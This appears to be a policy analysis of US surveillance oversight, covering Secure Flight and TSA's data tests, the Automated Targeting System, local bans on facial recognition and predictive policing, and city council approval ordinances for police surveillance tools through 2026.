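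Secure Flight started about four years later than TSA had first planned. In the meantime, airlines kept matching names against lists that the 9/11 Commission considered incomplete, and passengers who shared a name with a suspect went without a system meant to reduce mistaken matches. But GAO's audits suggest that the rider caused little of this delay. TSA kept missing its own deadlines, and as late as 2006 it had not issued the regulation that would require airlines to hand over the data it needed.

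The department never deployed either system without GAO's agreement, even though the president considered the requirement only advisory. This is good evidence that the rider worked, although TSA was so far behind that nobody can tell whether it would have defied GAO if it had finished a system.

### One hundred million records in a test

The freeze did not apply to tests, so TSA tested whether data from commercial brokers would improve its matching. A broker's records might, for example, supply a missing date of birth that would help distinguish a traveller from a suspect with the same name.

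GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), a July letter to congressional committees, reports that the contractor started with 43,000 names of people who had flown in June 2004 and added variations, such as Jon Doe or John Dough for John Doe. It sent about 240,000 names to three data companies, which returned more than 100 million records. The contractor used the best matches to fill gaps in the airline records, and TSA compared the completed records with the terrorist watch lists.

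TSA said the variations were meant to protect privacy by obscuring which names belonged to real passengers. They also extended the search to people with similar names who might not have flown that month.

The Privacy Act requires a federal agency to tell the public what personal records it keeps and why. In its autumn 2004 notices, TSA said it would receive only "authentication scores and codes" from the data companies and would not store commercial data. GAO found that the notices did not fully disclose whose data TSA would collect, what kinds, for what purpose, how it would store them, and how people could see or correct their records. A contract document that TSA posted online in January 2005 mentioned plans to supplement the airline records, but few travellers would have looked there.

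TSA published corrected notices in June 2005. Its officials said that nobody had suffered adverse consequences because the agency had used the data only for testing. GAO saw no sign that TSA had used the data to make decisions about specific people's travel, but it had not investigated whether TSA used the data for anything besides testing. The harm GAO identified was that people could not exercise their rights over records they did not know existed. A test exception that restricts only what an agency may do to passengers does not prevent that harm.

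It is less certain whether the test also broke the spending law. The Associated Press reported in *Feds Collect Data on Air Travelers* that TSA had collected the information "although Congress told it not to and it said it wouldn't". Section 522 barred tests of identity checks that relied on non-federal databases, but only until TSA had developed ways to measure their effect on security and GAO had reported on those measures. GAO had already reported on Secure Flight in February and March 2005, and in its July letter it found a breach of the Privacy Act but not of Section 522.

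Congress tightened the rule three months after the letter. Section 518 of the 2006 act replaced the conditional bar with a ban on spending money on any data from a non-federal source, apart from airlines' passenger records. The department's privacy office took until December 2006 to acknowledge that TSA had not complied with the Privacy Act, and it avoided the word "violate", according to Fox News' *Homeland Security Dept Admits It Violated Privacy Act for Airline Passenger Data*.

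### The Automated Targeting System

While GAO was auditing Secure Flight, Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, was already scoring travellers. It had built the Automated Targeting System to decide which cargo to inspect, and later began using it to assess people too. *Homeland Security assigns terror scores to travelers* (Associated Press, 2006) reported that the system had scored millions of people crossing US borders over the previous four years. Travellers could not see or directly challenge their scores, which the government intended to keep for 40 years.

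Some of the factors used in the scoring were innocent in themselves. FindLaw's *Homeland Security's Automated Program of Risk Assessments for Travelers* mentions one-way tickets, aisle seats, special meals and visits to the Middle East. Most people learned of the scoring from a notice the Department of Homeland Security published on 2 November 2006.

Critics soon said the program violated the ban on risk algorithms, which Congress had repeated in the 2006 act and again as section 514(e) of the 2007 act. EPIC's *Automated Targeting System* records that the Identity Project, a group that campaigns for the right to travel, made this argument in comments to the department. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, led a coalition that wanted the program suspended. The Identity Project argued that the clause prohibited the system because it barred funds to develop or test algorithms that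 assign risk to passengers who are not on a watch list, and the Automated Targeting System assigned risk to nearly everyone. Representative Martin Sabo, the Minnesota Democrat who wrote the ban, agreed. "Clearly the law prohibits testing or development" of such programs, he said in AviationPros' *Traveler Data Program Defied Ban, Critics Say* (2006).

The department replied that the clause did not cover the system and that the program was legal. The Department of Homeland Security's November notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006), had said that the department was not starting any new collection of information, only telling the public more about existing systems. Officials also denied keeping the program secret. Congressional testimony gave them some support, since it showed they had apparently described important parts of the program to lawmakers in the preceding months.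 Several key members of Congress nevertheless said they had known nothing about it.

The sentence about algorithms supports the critics in that it doesn't mention Secure Flight or TSA and covers all the money in the department's spending acts. It supports the department in that it sits in a section about domestic passenger screening and forbids only developing and testing. By late 2006 the targeting system had been in operation for several years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), so the department could have argued that it was running a finished system, which the clause did not forbid. But Congress can hardly have meant to ban experiments with risk scores while permitting their use on real travellers. The argument would also fail if the department was still revising the algorithms, as the critics believed.

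Nobody appears to have obtained a ruling. Congress assigned GAO to judge whether Secure Flight met its conditions and to report on it, but assigned no one to judge compliance with the ban on algorithms. The digital rights group EFF (2007) asked the department for all its records on the ban and received a partial release.

The dispute ended with changes to the program's privacy rules, but the scoring continued. After receiving 641 public comments on its notice, the Department of Homeland Security issued a new version in August 2007 that made the retention period much shorter and dropped one broad ground for sharing the data. EPIC welcomed both changes but objected that the risk assessments were still secret and that travellers could not have them reviewed.

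It is unclear when the ban on algorithms lapsed. Congress included it in the acts for fiscal years 2005, 2006 and 2007. None of these versions contained "hereafter" or similar wording, so the last would normally have expired on 30 September 2007 unless a later act renewed it.

### From matching names to assessing risk

When GAO approved Secure Flight, airlines sent in each passenger's details, and software scored how closely they resembled a watch-list record. A passenger who scored above a set threshold was a possible match. The score didn't estimate how dangerous the person was.

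TSA later adapted Secure Flight "to perform risk assessments", which a 2014 GAO report called a new function, distinct from matching names. Papers, Please!'s *GAO audit confirms TSA shift to pre-crime profiling of all air travelers* (2014), a post on the Identity Project's website, quotes the report. By then, the system classed every passenger as high, low or unknown risk. Passengers could be classed as low risk if they belonged to PreCheck, a scheme for faster screening that began in 2011, or if they met certain rules. High-risk passengers included people on watch lists and on other lists that officials had built from "high-risk criteria".

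According to EPIC, the department announced plans in 2012 to incorporate the border agency's scoring system, the Automated Targeting System, into Secure Flight. The department's data-mining report for 2017 described the border agency applying the system's risk assessments to Secure Flight passenger data.

The Identity Project describes all this as profiling every traveller in search of future crimes. TSA calls it "risk-based screening", and a practical argument for it is that screeners who spend less time on low-risk passengers have more time for others. But there was little evidence that it worked. According to the same post, GAO found that TSA lacked measures of whether Secure Flight was effective. GAO had also warned in 2009 that TSA had no plan to check periodically how well the name matching performed.

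GAO's original approval did not meaningfully cover risk assessment, because the tests it reviewed in 2009 were of name matching. TSA had considered adding the old CAPPS rules, which select passengers by the characteristics of their bookings, but GAO recorded that the agency had left them out. Nobody had asked whether rules for identifying high-risk travellers who were not on a watch list would produce many false positives, or how those travellers could appeal.

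But TSA probably did not need a new approval. The ten conditions governed the deployment of a named program and its successors, and Secure Flight kept its name. They did not require another review if the program changed after GAO approved it. By 2010 the instruction for GAO to continue its review came from a conference report, the negotiators' explanation of a spending bill, which suggests the statutory freeze may already have ended. GAO could still audit the new function, as it did in 2014, but its findings no longer blocked any funding.

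The ban on risk algorithms would have been a more serious obstacle if it had still been in force. Even then, the clause exempted people on "government watch lists", and TSA could have argued that it placed high-risk passengers on lists before it flagged them. The clause didn't define the term, so the outcome would have depended on whether a list that officials generate from criteria counts as a watch list.

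## How were moratoria on facial recognition and predictive policing written, and how long did they last?

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from buying or deploying facial recognition until a statute expressly allowed it, and it passed such a statute the next year. San Francisco's 2019 ban has no end date and was still in the city's code in late 2025. The councils of Santa Cruz and Pittsburgh can vote to lift their restrictions on facial recognition and predictive policing. Both cities had already stopped using predictive software when the councils adopted them.

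Most local bans on police facial recognition passed within a three-year span. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. It found no new bans in 2022 or 2023, and by then some cities had repealed theirs.

### Four ways for a ban to end

The simplest way to end a moratorium is to set an expiration date, as Colorado did for its moratorium on new facial recognition contracts for schools. Lawmakers have to pass this kind of ban again to keep it in force.

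Other bans last until the council votes to allow a particular use. Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances at Title One* (2020), in its August 2020 version, prohibited facial recognition and predictive policing "without the approval of City Council". The council could approve a tool by resolution, but only after finding that it did not perpetuate bias, was in line with peer-reviewed research and "poses no risk to the civil rights and liberties of residents". No police tool could pass that last test if it were read literally, so the council would have had to read it loosely to approve one. PublicSource reported that the version passed in September let the public safety director authorise either technology in an emergency for up to 90 days without a vote.

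The Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB2031* (2021) barred local police forces from buying or deploying facial recognition unless the purchase or deployment was "expressly authorized by statute". A resolution was not enough, and neither was a statute that did not mention facial recognition. A department therefore could not rely on its general power to investigate crime, much as section 111 had prevented agencies from using a general counterterrorism budget to deploy Total Information Awareness.

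San Francisco's ban has no expiration date. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for any city department "to obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city-issued software or devices. Oakland's ban uses almost the same verbs and adds "request", while the municipal code of Sebastopol, a small city north of San Francisco, applies them to predictive policing as well. A council can still repeal a permanent ban by an ordinary vote. Santa Cruz's council can approve one tool and keep its ban on everything else, while San Francisco's Board of Supervisors would have to change the law to do the same.

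| Place and year | What lawmakers prohibited | What ends it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City use of face recognition | Repeal or amendment | The board kept the ban when it revised the ordinance in 2024 |
| Oakland, 2019 and 2021 | City use of face recognition, then also other remote biometrics and predictive policing | Repeal or amendment | The council widened the ban after less than two years |
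| Santa Cruz, 2020 | City use of face recognition and predictive policing | Council resolution with set findings | Police had dropped predictive software in 2017 |
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | City acquisition or use of both technologies | Council approval | The city had suspended its predictive program in June 2020 |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Face recognition by the city and by businesses open to the public | Repeal or amendment | The council covered businesses despite industry lobbying |
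| Virginia, 2021 | Purchase or deployment of facial recognition by local and campus police | A statute that expressly authorises it | The legislature replaced the ban after about a year |

A police department can also stop using facial recognition on its own. Milwaukee's police banned it "for now" in February 2026 after a public outcry, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The ACLU of Wisconsin had waited five months for records on the department's use of the technology, then learned that the department did not track requests to use it in individual investigations. Because the department imposed the ban itself, it can presumably lift it without the council's approval.

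### Would better software justify lifting a ban?

San Francisco's supervisors passed their facial recognition ban by 8 votes to 1 in May 2019. Lee Hepner, an aide to its sponsor, Aaron Peskin, gave two reasons for the ban in ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*: the software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and the power to identify anyone in public would discourage people from exercising their freedoms.

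These reasons support different kinds of law. A moratorium makes sense if the problem is error, because the software may improve, but better software would increase the power to follow people. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Fortune (2019) that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance".

Frank Noto of Stop Crime SF, a community group, told the ABA Journal that the group favoured a moratorium over a permanent ban in San Francisco, because a ban would rule out uses such as identifying a kidnap victim or a lost person with dementia. Daniel Castro, vice president of a technology think tank, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* that the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology".

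The evidence on error was less direct than either side tended to suggest. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research had tested commercial face software and found error rates 11.8 to 19.2 percentage points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. But that software classified faces as male or female, which is a different task from matching a photograph to a database. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, cited university research on four matching programs that found no gap in accuracy. A council can't learn from either result how a particular product will perform on the blurred stills that detectives often have.

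San Francisco's ban has lasted partly because it took no working tool away from the police, who had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The board has also fixed practical problems without reconsidering the ban itself. In December 2019, it amended the law to let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition that they can't delete, as long as they don't use the feature.

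The ban also survived Proposition E, a much larger change that voters passed in March 2024. It lets San Francisco's police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy to the board, and keep using it after that unless the board rejects the policy. Surveillance ordinances usually require approval before use. But the clause on face recognition applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the police can't use the new exception for face recognition. In December 2024, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) reduced departments' reporting duties and again left the ban in place.

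### Virginia's ban and its replacement

Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had already been running facial recognition searches with Clearview AI without the knowledge of city leaders, and Virginia's 2021 bill was a response, according to CPO Magazine. The House of Delegates accepted the governor's amendment to the bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban did not apply to the State Police or airport police, Government Technology reported.

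Sheriffs objected that the final version of Virginia's bill did not let local governments, such as city councils, approve facial recognition for their police. In Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*, John Jones of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association said that earlier versions had let localities decide after hearing from the public, whereas the final one "freezes the use of facial recognition".

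On 27 April 2022 Virginia enacted a law replacing its short-lived ban on facial recognition. The bill, sponsored in the Senate by the Democrat Scott Surovell, received 54 votes in a Republican House and 27 in a Democratic Senate. Its supporters included every Senate member of the Legislative Black Caucus, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Both parties supplied votes to lift the ban at the first opportunity, and the blocking minority that Rosenzweig had feared in Congress did not appear in Virginia.

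The new law, Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), replaced a one-sentence prohibition with detailed rules:

- Police may use facial recognition for 14 listed purposes. These include identifying someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, a missing person, a witness or a body.
- They may not track an identified person through public space in real time, or build a database of faces from live video.
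- A match cannot help establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.
- Each department must publish a policy at least as strict as the State Police model, log every search and post yearly figures.
- An operator who searches for an unauthorised purpose commits a misdemeanour, and the department must dismiss anyone who does it twice.

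The law also sets an accuracy threshold. The software must have scored at least 98 percent "true positives" on a relevant dataset in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, and must show "minimal" differences across race, skin tone, ethnicity and sex. A true positive means that the software finds the right person when that person is in the database, so a system at the threshold misses 2 such people in 100. The true positive rate doesn't measure how often the software returns an innocent stranger's name when the right person is absent, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests.

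*Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in Georgetown's law and technology review, criticised the threshold because a product needs to reach it on only one set of data. It also noted that Virginia, unlike Colorado and Washington, did not protect people exercising their right to protest. The Security Industry Association called the law the most stringent of its kind in the country. Its members have a commercial interest in police being allowed to buy the technology, but the law's criminal penalties and its bar on using matches for warrants are real constraints.

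The biggest change was that the 2022 act authorises every local department at once, whereas the 2021 act had required a vote of the legislature. A department that wants to buy a system now only has to notify its city or county's governing body in writing 30 days beforehand. The 2022 act did not restore the local vote that the sheriffs had mentioned. The 2021 legislature had also tried to set terms for any future authorisation, including that police keep the system under their exclusive control. The 2022 legislature was not bound by those terms, and it let police search a company's own collection of faces for authorised purposes.

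### What Virginia's police did with the permission

Virginia police departments could start using facial recognition once the State Police published a model policy, due by January 2023. Lawmakers had ordered a study of the results, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). It found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The State Police owned a system but reported no searches in three years and gave it up in March 2024.

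The researchers surveyed 199 local and campus departments in May and June 2025 to find out why no department had reported any use. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used the technology, even through another agency or a vendor. The other three had used it. Two had withheld their figures to protect continuing investigations, as the law permits, and the third had not known it had to report.

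Most of the non-users, 132 departments, had never considered facial recognition. When asked why, with more than one answer allowed, 67 cited a lack of money and 57 said they had not thought of it. Only eight answers concerned the difficulty of complying with the state's policy or reporting rules, so strict regulation was not the main obstacle.

The survey relies on self-reporting by departments and left out sheriffs' offices, whose association had criticised the ban. Within those limits, it suggests that the 2021 freeze had little effect on most local police. The replacement law also went untested, because the legislature had asked for findings on accuracy across demographic groups and on the outcome of investigations, but the department had no searches to analyse. The duty to publish yearly figures was due to end on 1 July 2026, although the Code of Virginia still contained the accuracy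 threshold for campus police that month.

### Why lawmakers reversed course

In May 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributed the reversals to a surge in crime and increased lobbying by developers. In New Orleans, which repealed its ban that July, reported homicides had risen 67% in two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent said technology was needed to solve them. The increase explains why councillors were under pressure, but it does not show that the ban had caused any killings or made them harder to solve.

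Usage figures from police elsewhere are not convincing evidence that a ban raises crime or that repealing one reduces it. The ABA Journal reported that facial recognition had led to nearly 3,000 arrests in New York City over five and a half years. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, ran about 1,000 searches in 2018 and could point to at least one arrest since adopting the software in 2017. A trial on a New York bridge detected no faces within acceptable limits. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to compare similar cases investigated with and without the software and count wrongful arrests, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

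Lobbying is hard to assess as a cause because it does not always succeed. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* describes the 2020 campaign against Portland's ordinance. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, shops and concert venues, and Oregon's bankers wanted to be able to give police facial recognition evidence after robberies. The council still included businesses in the ban, with an exception for uses needed to comply with other laws.

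Virginia's reversal is also consistent with legislators having used the pause to decide what they would accept. The accuracy threshold and the rule on warrants address critics' objections to unregulated use. But few local departments adopted the technology afterwards, which suggests that legislators were not responding to a widespread need among police. They may have wanted to make it available to the few departments that would use it, or have been persuaded by worries about crime that the technology then did little to address.

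### Predictive policing: bans on software that police had dropped

Santa Cruz was among the first American cities to adopt predictive policing, using place-based software from the company PredPol. The police department dropped it in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. The city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing on 23 June 2020. KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* (2020) reports that Mills supported the ban, saying that the practice had "put officers in conflict with communities". Nearly 400 residents had signed an ACLU petition in favour of the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

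Pittsburgh also suspended its forecasting program first, in June 2020, over concerns about racial bias, and Councilor Corey O'Connor introduced the bill in August. O'Connor acknowledged to Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) that the city was not using the technology, but he was concerned that Mayor Bill Peduto had said only that there were no plans to restart it "at this time". O'Connor said that if the software proved accurate in five years, officials could come to the council and make their case.

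Neither ban therefore ended an active program. Each meant that restarting one would require a public vote, whereas previously a chief or mayor could have done so privately. The Los Angeles Police Department ended its PredPol contract in 2020 without a ban, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget, after internal auditors could not determine whether the department's data-driven programs worked.

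The main argument against predictive policing software was that it learns from records shaped by past patrols and then sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods. A resident described these "feedback loops" to Pittsburgh's council, according to TribLive. PredPol's chief executive, Brian Macdonald, told KQED that the company never used arrest data or demographic information, and made predictions only for crimes with a clear victim, such as burglary and car theft. Victims usually report those crimes, so his reply weakens the argument about arrests. It doesn't fully answer the concern about feedback loops, because people's willingness to call the police also varies by neighbourhood. It also doesn't show that the forecasts reduced crime.

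The definitions determine how much of this work a department can resume under another name. Pittsburgh's draft covered any software used to predict "information or trends on crime", which could have included ordinary statistics. In 2021, Oakland City Council more precisely banned algorithms that forecast high-risk places or times, or people likely to be connected to a crime, but exempted software used solely to map past crime, such as heat maps. An Oakland commander can therefore look at a map of last month's burglaries and send patrols to the densest cluster. That may produce much the same patrols as a forecast, and any bias in the records will affect both, but with a map the officer makes the prediction and can be asked to explain it.

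San Francisco does not ban predictive policing software. Its code lists software "designed to forecast criminal activity or criminality" as a surveillance technology, so the police once needed the Board of Supervisors' approval before using it. Since Proposition E, they can use such software for a year before submitting a policy.

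## How does a city council approve a surveillance tool, and how often does it refuse?

Outright refusals are hard to find under the surveillance ordinances, which the ACLU calls Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) laws. In *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a study for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) found that Oakland had reviewed seven technologies by December 2020 and approved all seven. But the approvals were not automatic, and in Somerville, Massachusetts, police withdrew two requests before the council could decide them.

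### The procedure in the model bill

The ACLU model bill of April 2024 requires a department to write two documents before it asks for a vote. One is the surveillance impact report, in which the department must explain how the tool works, what it is for and what it will cost. If the department won't use the tool evenly across the city, it must explain how it will choose where to use it. It must also identify possible harm to civil rights and the specific measures that will prevent that harm.

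The surveillance use policy sets the rules for the staff who operate the tool. It lists permitted and prohibited uses, the data the tool will collect, and any it may pick up by accident. The department has to explain why it can't delete the data sooner. The policy also specifies which agencies may see the data, who will audit the system, and how residents can complain. Both documents are legally enforceable.

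The request then goes through these steps:

1. The department posts both documents on the city's website for at least 21 days.
2. The council holds a public hearing and takes spoken, written and online testimony.
3. The council can ask the department to revise either document.
4. The council votes. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that the uses will not discriminate or have a disparate impact on any group.
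5. Each year the department reports on how it used the tool, who received the data, what complaints came in, whether staff broke the policy and what the tool cost. It holds a public meeting on the report within 30 days.
6. The council decides whether the tool still meets the standard. If not, it must stop the use or order changes to the policy.

The bill also requires the council to publish yearly counts of requests, approvals, rejections and demands for changes. A city could calculate its refusal rate from these counts, although the bill doesn't require a separate count of requests that departments withdraw.

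Most enacted laws follow this outline but soften parts of it. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, a review of 16 local laws that Rebecca Williams published in April 2021, found that none had adopted the ACLU's language on disparate impact in full. Oakland's law is stricter than the model in one respect because, according to EFF, the council must also find that no alternative could achieve the same goal for less money or with less harm to civil liberties. Police who want cameras therefore have to explain why something less intrusive, such as better street lighting, would not work.

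Few councillors have the technical knowledge to check such claims themselves. The model bill creates an advisory committee, but its job is to offer broad guidance once a year. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of resident volunteers, examines each proposal before the council does. San Francisco gave this work to a 15-member technology committee, 13 of whose members run city departments or, in one case, the Board of Supervisors. EFF points out that such officials might hesitate to reject another agency's request. Williams counted only four places with any independent review.

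### Berkeley's cameras

In March 2025 Berkeley's council approved 16 new locations for police cameras and told the city to switch its supplier to Flock Safety. The police then submitted an acquisition report, the city's version of an impact report, on Flock's cameras. On 22 July the council accepted the report and reaffirmed the use policies it had adopted in 2023, but also ordered five changes.

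Berkeley's police drafted a revised policy, and the city's Police Accountability Board checked it before a council meeting scheduled for 24 March 2026. The board's *BMC 2.99 Compliance Review* (2026) found that the police had made most but not all of the changes. The council had ordered "biannual" audits (two a year), but the draft still said "biennial" (one every two years).

In a larger change, the draft also deleted the old policy's ban on police connecting the cameras to licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and other analytical systems. It allowed any integration that was "not otherwise prohibited". Berkeley's separate ban on face recognition would still apply, but officers could view camera footage and plate records in the same system. The board asked the council to restore the prohibition or require a new report on the combined system.

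The second item for the March meeting was a new program called Community Video Streams, which would let police view video from private cameras if the owners volunteered them. Owners could withdraw access at any time. The city's existing agreement with Flock covered the first four years, after which the program would cost about $65,000 a year. Police filed an acquisition report and two policies on 21 February.

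The board found that the police had filed the right documents but had left out much of the information the law required. Berkeley's code requires a policy to state how long the city will keep data, why that period is appropriate, how staff will delete the data, and when they may keep it longer. The draft policy included none of this. The report also had to describe the experience of comparable places, including unexpected costs. It cited Oakland, San Francisco and three other jurisdictions, all favourably.

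Oakland's privacy commission voted 4–2 against the policy needed to connect private cameras to Flock's system, but the city council approved the Flock contract 7–1 after adding limits on other agencies' access to the data. Alameda County postponed a decision on extending its own Flock contract in February 2026.

The board still recommended approving both Berkeley items with modifications, and it listed eight conditions for the video streams. It wrote its letter on 11 March, before the council meeting, so the letter doesn't show what the council did with the advice. Without the review, councillors could easily have missed the deleted prohibition in a long policy. But the letter also shows the weakness of approval with conditions, because eight months after the council ordered its changes, the police had not written all of them into the policy.

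### From Seattle to 26 jurisdictions

Seattle passed an early surveillance law in 2013 and replaced it in 2017. According to EFF, the current movement began in 2014, when the ACLU's California affiliates wrote a model ordinance. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, adopted the movement's first law in 2016. At least seven more places followed in 2018, including Berkeley, Cambridge and the Bay Area's BART rail system.

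DeGroff and Cahn counted 15 laws at the end of 2020, and EFF later compared the first 18. An undated ACLU page gives 24. In December 2026, the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* put the number at 26 jurisdictions, with nearly 18 million residents. The ACLU of Wisconsin also counts 26, including Madison and St. Louis.

The best current figure is 26, but it may leave out some of the laws passed in 2026. It also probably includes New York City, since the population total would be hard to reach without the city's more than 8 million people. New York's law does not require a vote, so 26 is only an approximate count of the places where lawmakers must approve a tool.

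New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 gives the public 45 days to comment on a draft policy, but the comments go to the police commissioner. The city's charter does not give the council authority to deny the police a surveillance technology, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by Restore the Fourth, which campaigns for these laws.

In April 2025 the council announced that it had strengthened the act. Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance* describes new twice-yearly reports on tools the police have acquired or retired, and twice-yearly audits of facial recognition. The amendments responded to concerns about oversight under the original law. *Surveillance report*, a summary by Hogan Lovells, the law firm that worked on DeGroff and Cahn's study, had described early police compliance as minimal.

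The original version of New Orleans's 2020 law included a full approval process and a system of reports, but the council removed both before passing it. The final law banned certain technologies instead.

### The laws of 2026

At least four cities adopted surveillance ordinances in 2026. Two of them clearly made council approval the general rule for new tools.

| City | When adopted | Must the council vote before purchase or use? |
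|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | April | Yes, for many kinds of surveillance technology |
| Urbana, Illinois | August | Yes, for new police technology and databases |
| Anchorage, Alaska | By early November | Unclear; the law adds reporting and oversight duties |
| Atlanta, Georgia | December | Only for the highest-risk tools, under the version described just before the vote |

Austin's law followed a dispute about security cameras in parks. A $2 million contract for camera trailers came before the council in the summer of 2025 and again on 5 February 2026, and the city withdrew it both times after objections (Thompson, 2026, *Austin surveillance guidelines passed*). That day, the council also passed a resolution, the *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (City of Austin, 2026), which gave the city manager until 23 April to return with an ordinance.

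The council adopted the ordinance on that date by 10 votes to 0, according to the vote tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). Departments need approval before they buy, use or accept funding for many kinds of surveillance technology. They also need it before they use an existing tool in a new way or share its data with another agency, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*. In *Item 29*, the sponsor, Vela, proposed two late changes: posting the documents four weeks before a vote instead of two, and reporting on emergency use within 60 days instead of 120. The council passed the ordinance "as amended".

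The Anchorage assembly's ordinance covers drones, AI programs and licence plate readers, according to *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (Hughes, 2026). If the ordinance only requires reporting, it is closer to New York's law than to Austin's.

Atlanta sorted its tools into three levels of risk. The draft that the council debated in November would have required public comment or full council approval for high-impact police technology, according to Llerena (2026), in *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*. The ACLU of Georgia described the levels on 3 December, a few days before the vote:

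- Level I covers routine equipment such as dashboard cameras and replacement body cameras.
- Level II covers licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, new camera networks and some drone programs. The department must write an impact report and a use policy.
- Level III covers facial recognition, persistent tracking of individuals, AI that profiles or ranks people, and major links between databases. Only these tools need a public hearing and a council vote.

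The ordinance, which the council passed unanimously, also requires a public list of the city's surveillance tools, regular audits, annual reports and an oversight panel with a technical expert whom the ACLU chooses (95.5 WSB, *Atlanta City Council approves new Flock camera regulations despite privacy concerns*, 2026). Mayor Andre Dickens said the rules would strengthen privacy and help keep the city safe. Devin Franklin of the Southern Center for Human Rights called them "half measures", and the ACLU of Georgia (2026) said the city had missed an opportunity.

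If the final law kept the levels described on 3 December, plate readers are in Level II and the ordinance does not require a council vote on them. Plate readers had caused much of the concern because several officers in the Atlanta area had faced criminal charges or discipline for allegedly using Flock's readers for personal searches. The council might still vote on a contract under the city's ordinary purchasing rules, but it would not have to apply a civil liberties standard.

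Levels are useful because a council shouldn't spend a hearing on a replacement dashboard camera. The ACLU of Georgia's own proposal also had a cut-off, and would have required a vote only on contracts and donations worth more than $20,000. A price limit is easier to apply than a judgment about risk, but it would exempt cheap tools no matter how intrusive they were.

### Do councils approve almost everything?

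EFF, which supports these ordinances, warns that councils may become "mere rubber stamps". Some opponents of police surveillance go further, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which called for an end to the CCOPS campaign. Such critics argue that an approval process entrenches the tools by giving them official standing.

The early record partly supports these critics. Besides Oakland's seven approvals, Williams found six places where agencies had put licence plate readers through the process and had apparently won approval each time. In September 2025, Seattle's council expanded a police camera pilot to new areas and let police connect more video feeds to their real-time crime centre. Neither DeGroff and Cahn nor Williams reported a council voting down a tool, but they weren't trying to calculate a refusal rate, and many of the laws were only two or three years old.

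Supporters reply that the process changes what departments ask for and what they get. Oakland's drones are the best-documented example. In February 2020 the privacy commission questioned a police report on the emergency use of drones because members thought the police had violated the ordinance. The commission sent the proposed drone policy to a special committee over concerns about filming large crowds, and debated it at three meetings before the council approved it that December. The police could acquire only drones whose capabilities matched the policy and could not spend city money on them.

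The commission had also rejected reports for lack of detail. A tally of final votes would omit all this and count the drones simply as approved. But policy changes restrict the police only if someone checks compliance, and the evidence on checking is weaker.

Fifteen of the 16 laws Williams reviewed required annual reports, but she found reports for 2020 online for only five places. Some of those reports contained little evidence. BART described a tool as cost-effective without comparing it with anything else. Seattle relied on a lack of complaints to judge whether its tools affected some groups more than others, but people who don't know that police are watching them can't complain. Without better reports, a council has little basis for withdrawing an approval at the annual review.

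Some agencies complied closely. BART published its documents before both 2019 board meetings at which directors discussed and approved surveillance tools, and its 2020 annual report covered all seven technologies it was using. Seattle's reports had gaps but were the most complete and the easiest to find.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote detailed reports but was slow to reach decisions. Its second annual report, in February 2020, ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments, including 26 that the police were using. That October, a council committee was still considering whether to approve the technologies and asked for more data. The police already had ShotSpotter, a system of sensors that detects gunfire. The committee asked how many shots residents had reported that the sensors had missed, which would help show whether the system worked.

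### Requests that never reached a vote

Somerville's police asked to use licence plate readers and BriefCam, software that searches video footage. They withdrew both requests after councillors objected to the impact reports, according to the group Restore the Fourth. The group also says documents show that the prospect of an ordinance in neighbouring Cambridge stopped a planned partnership between the police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company.

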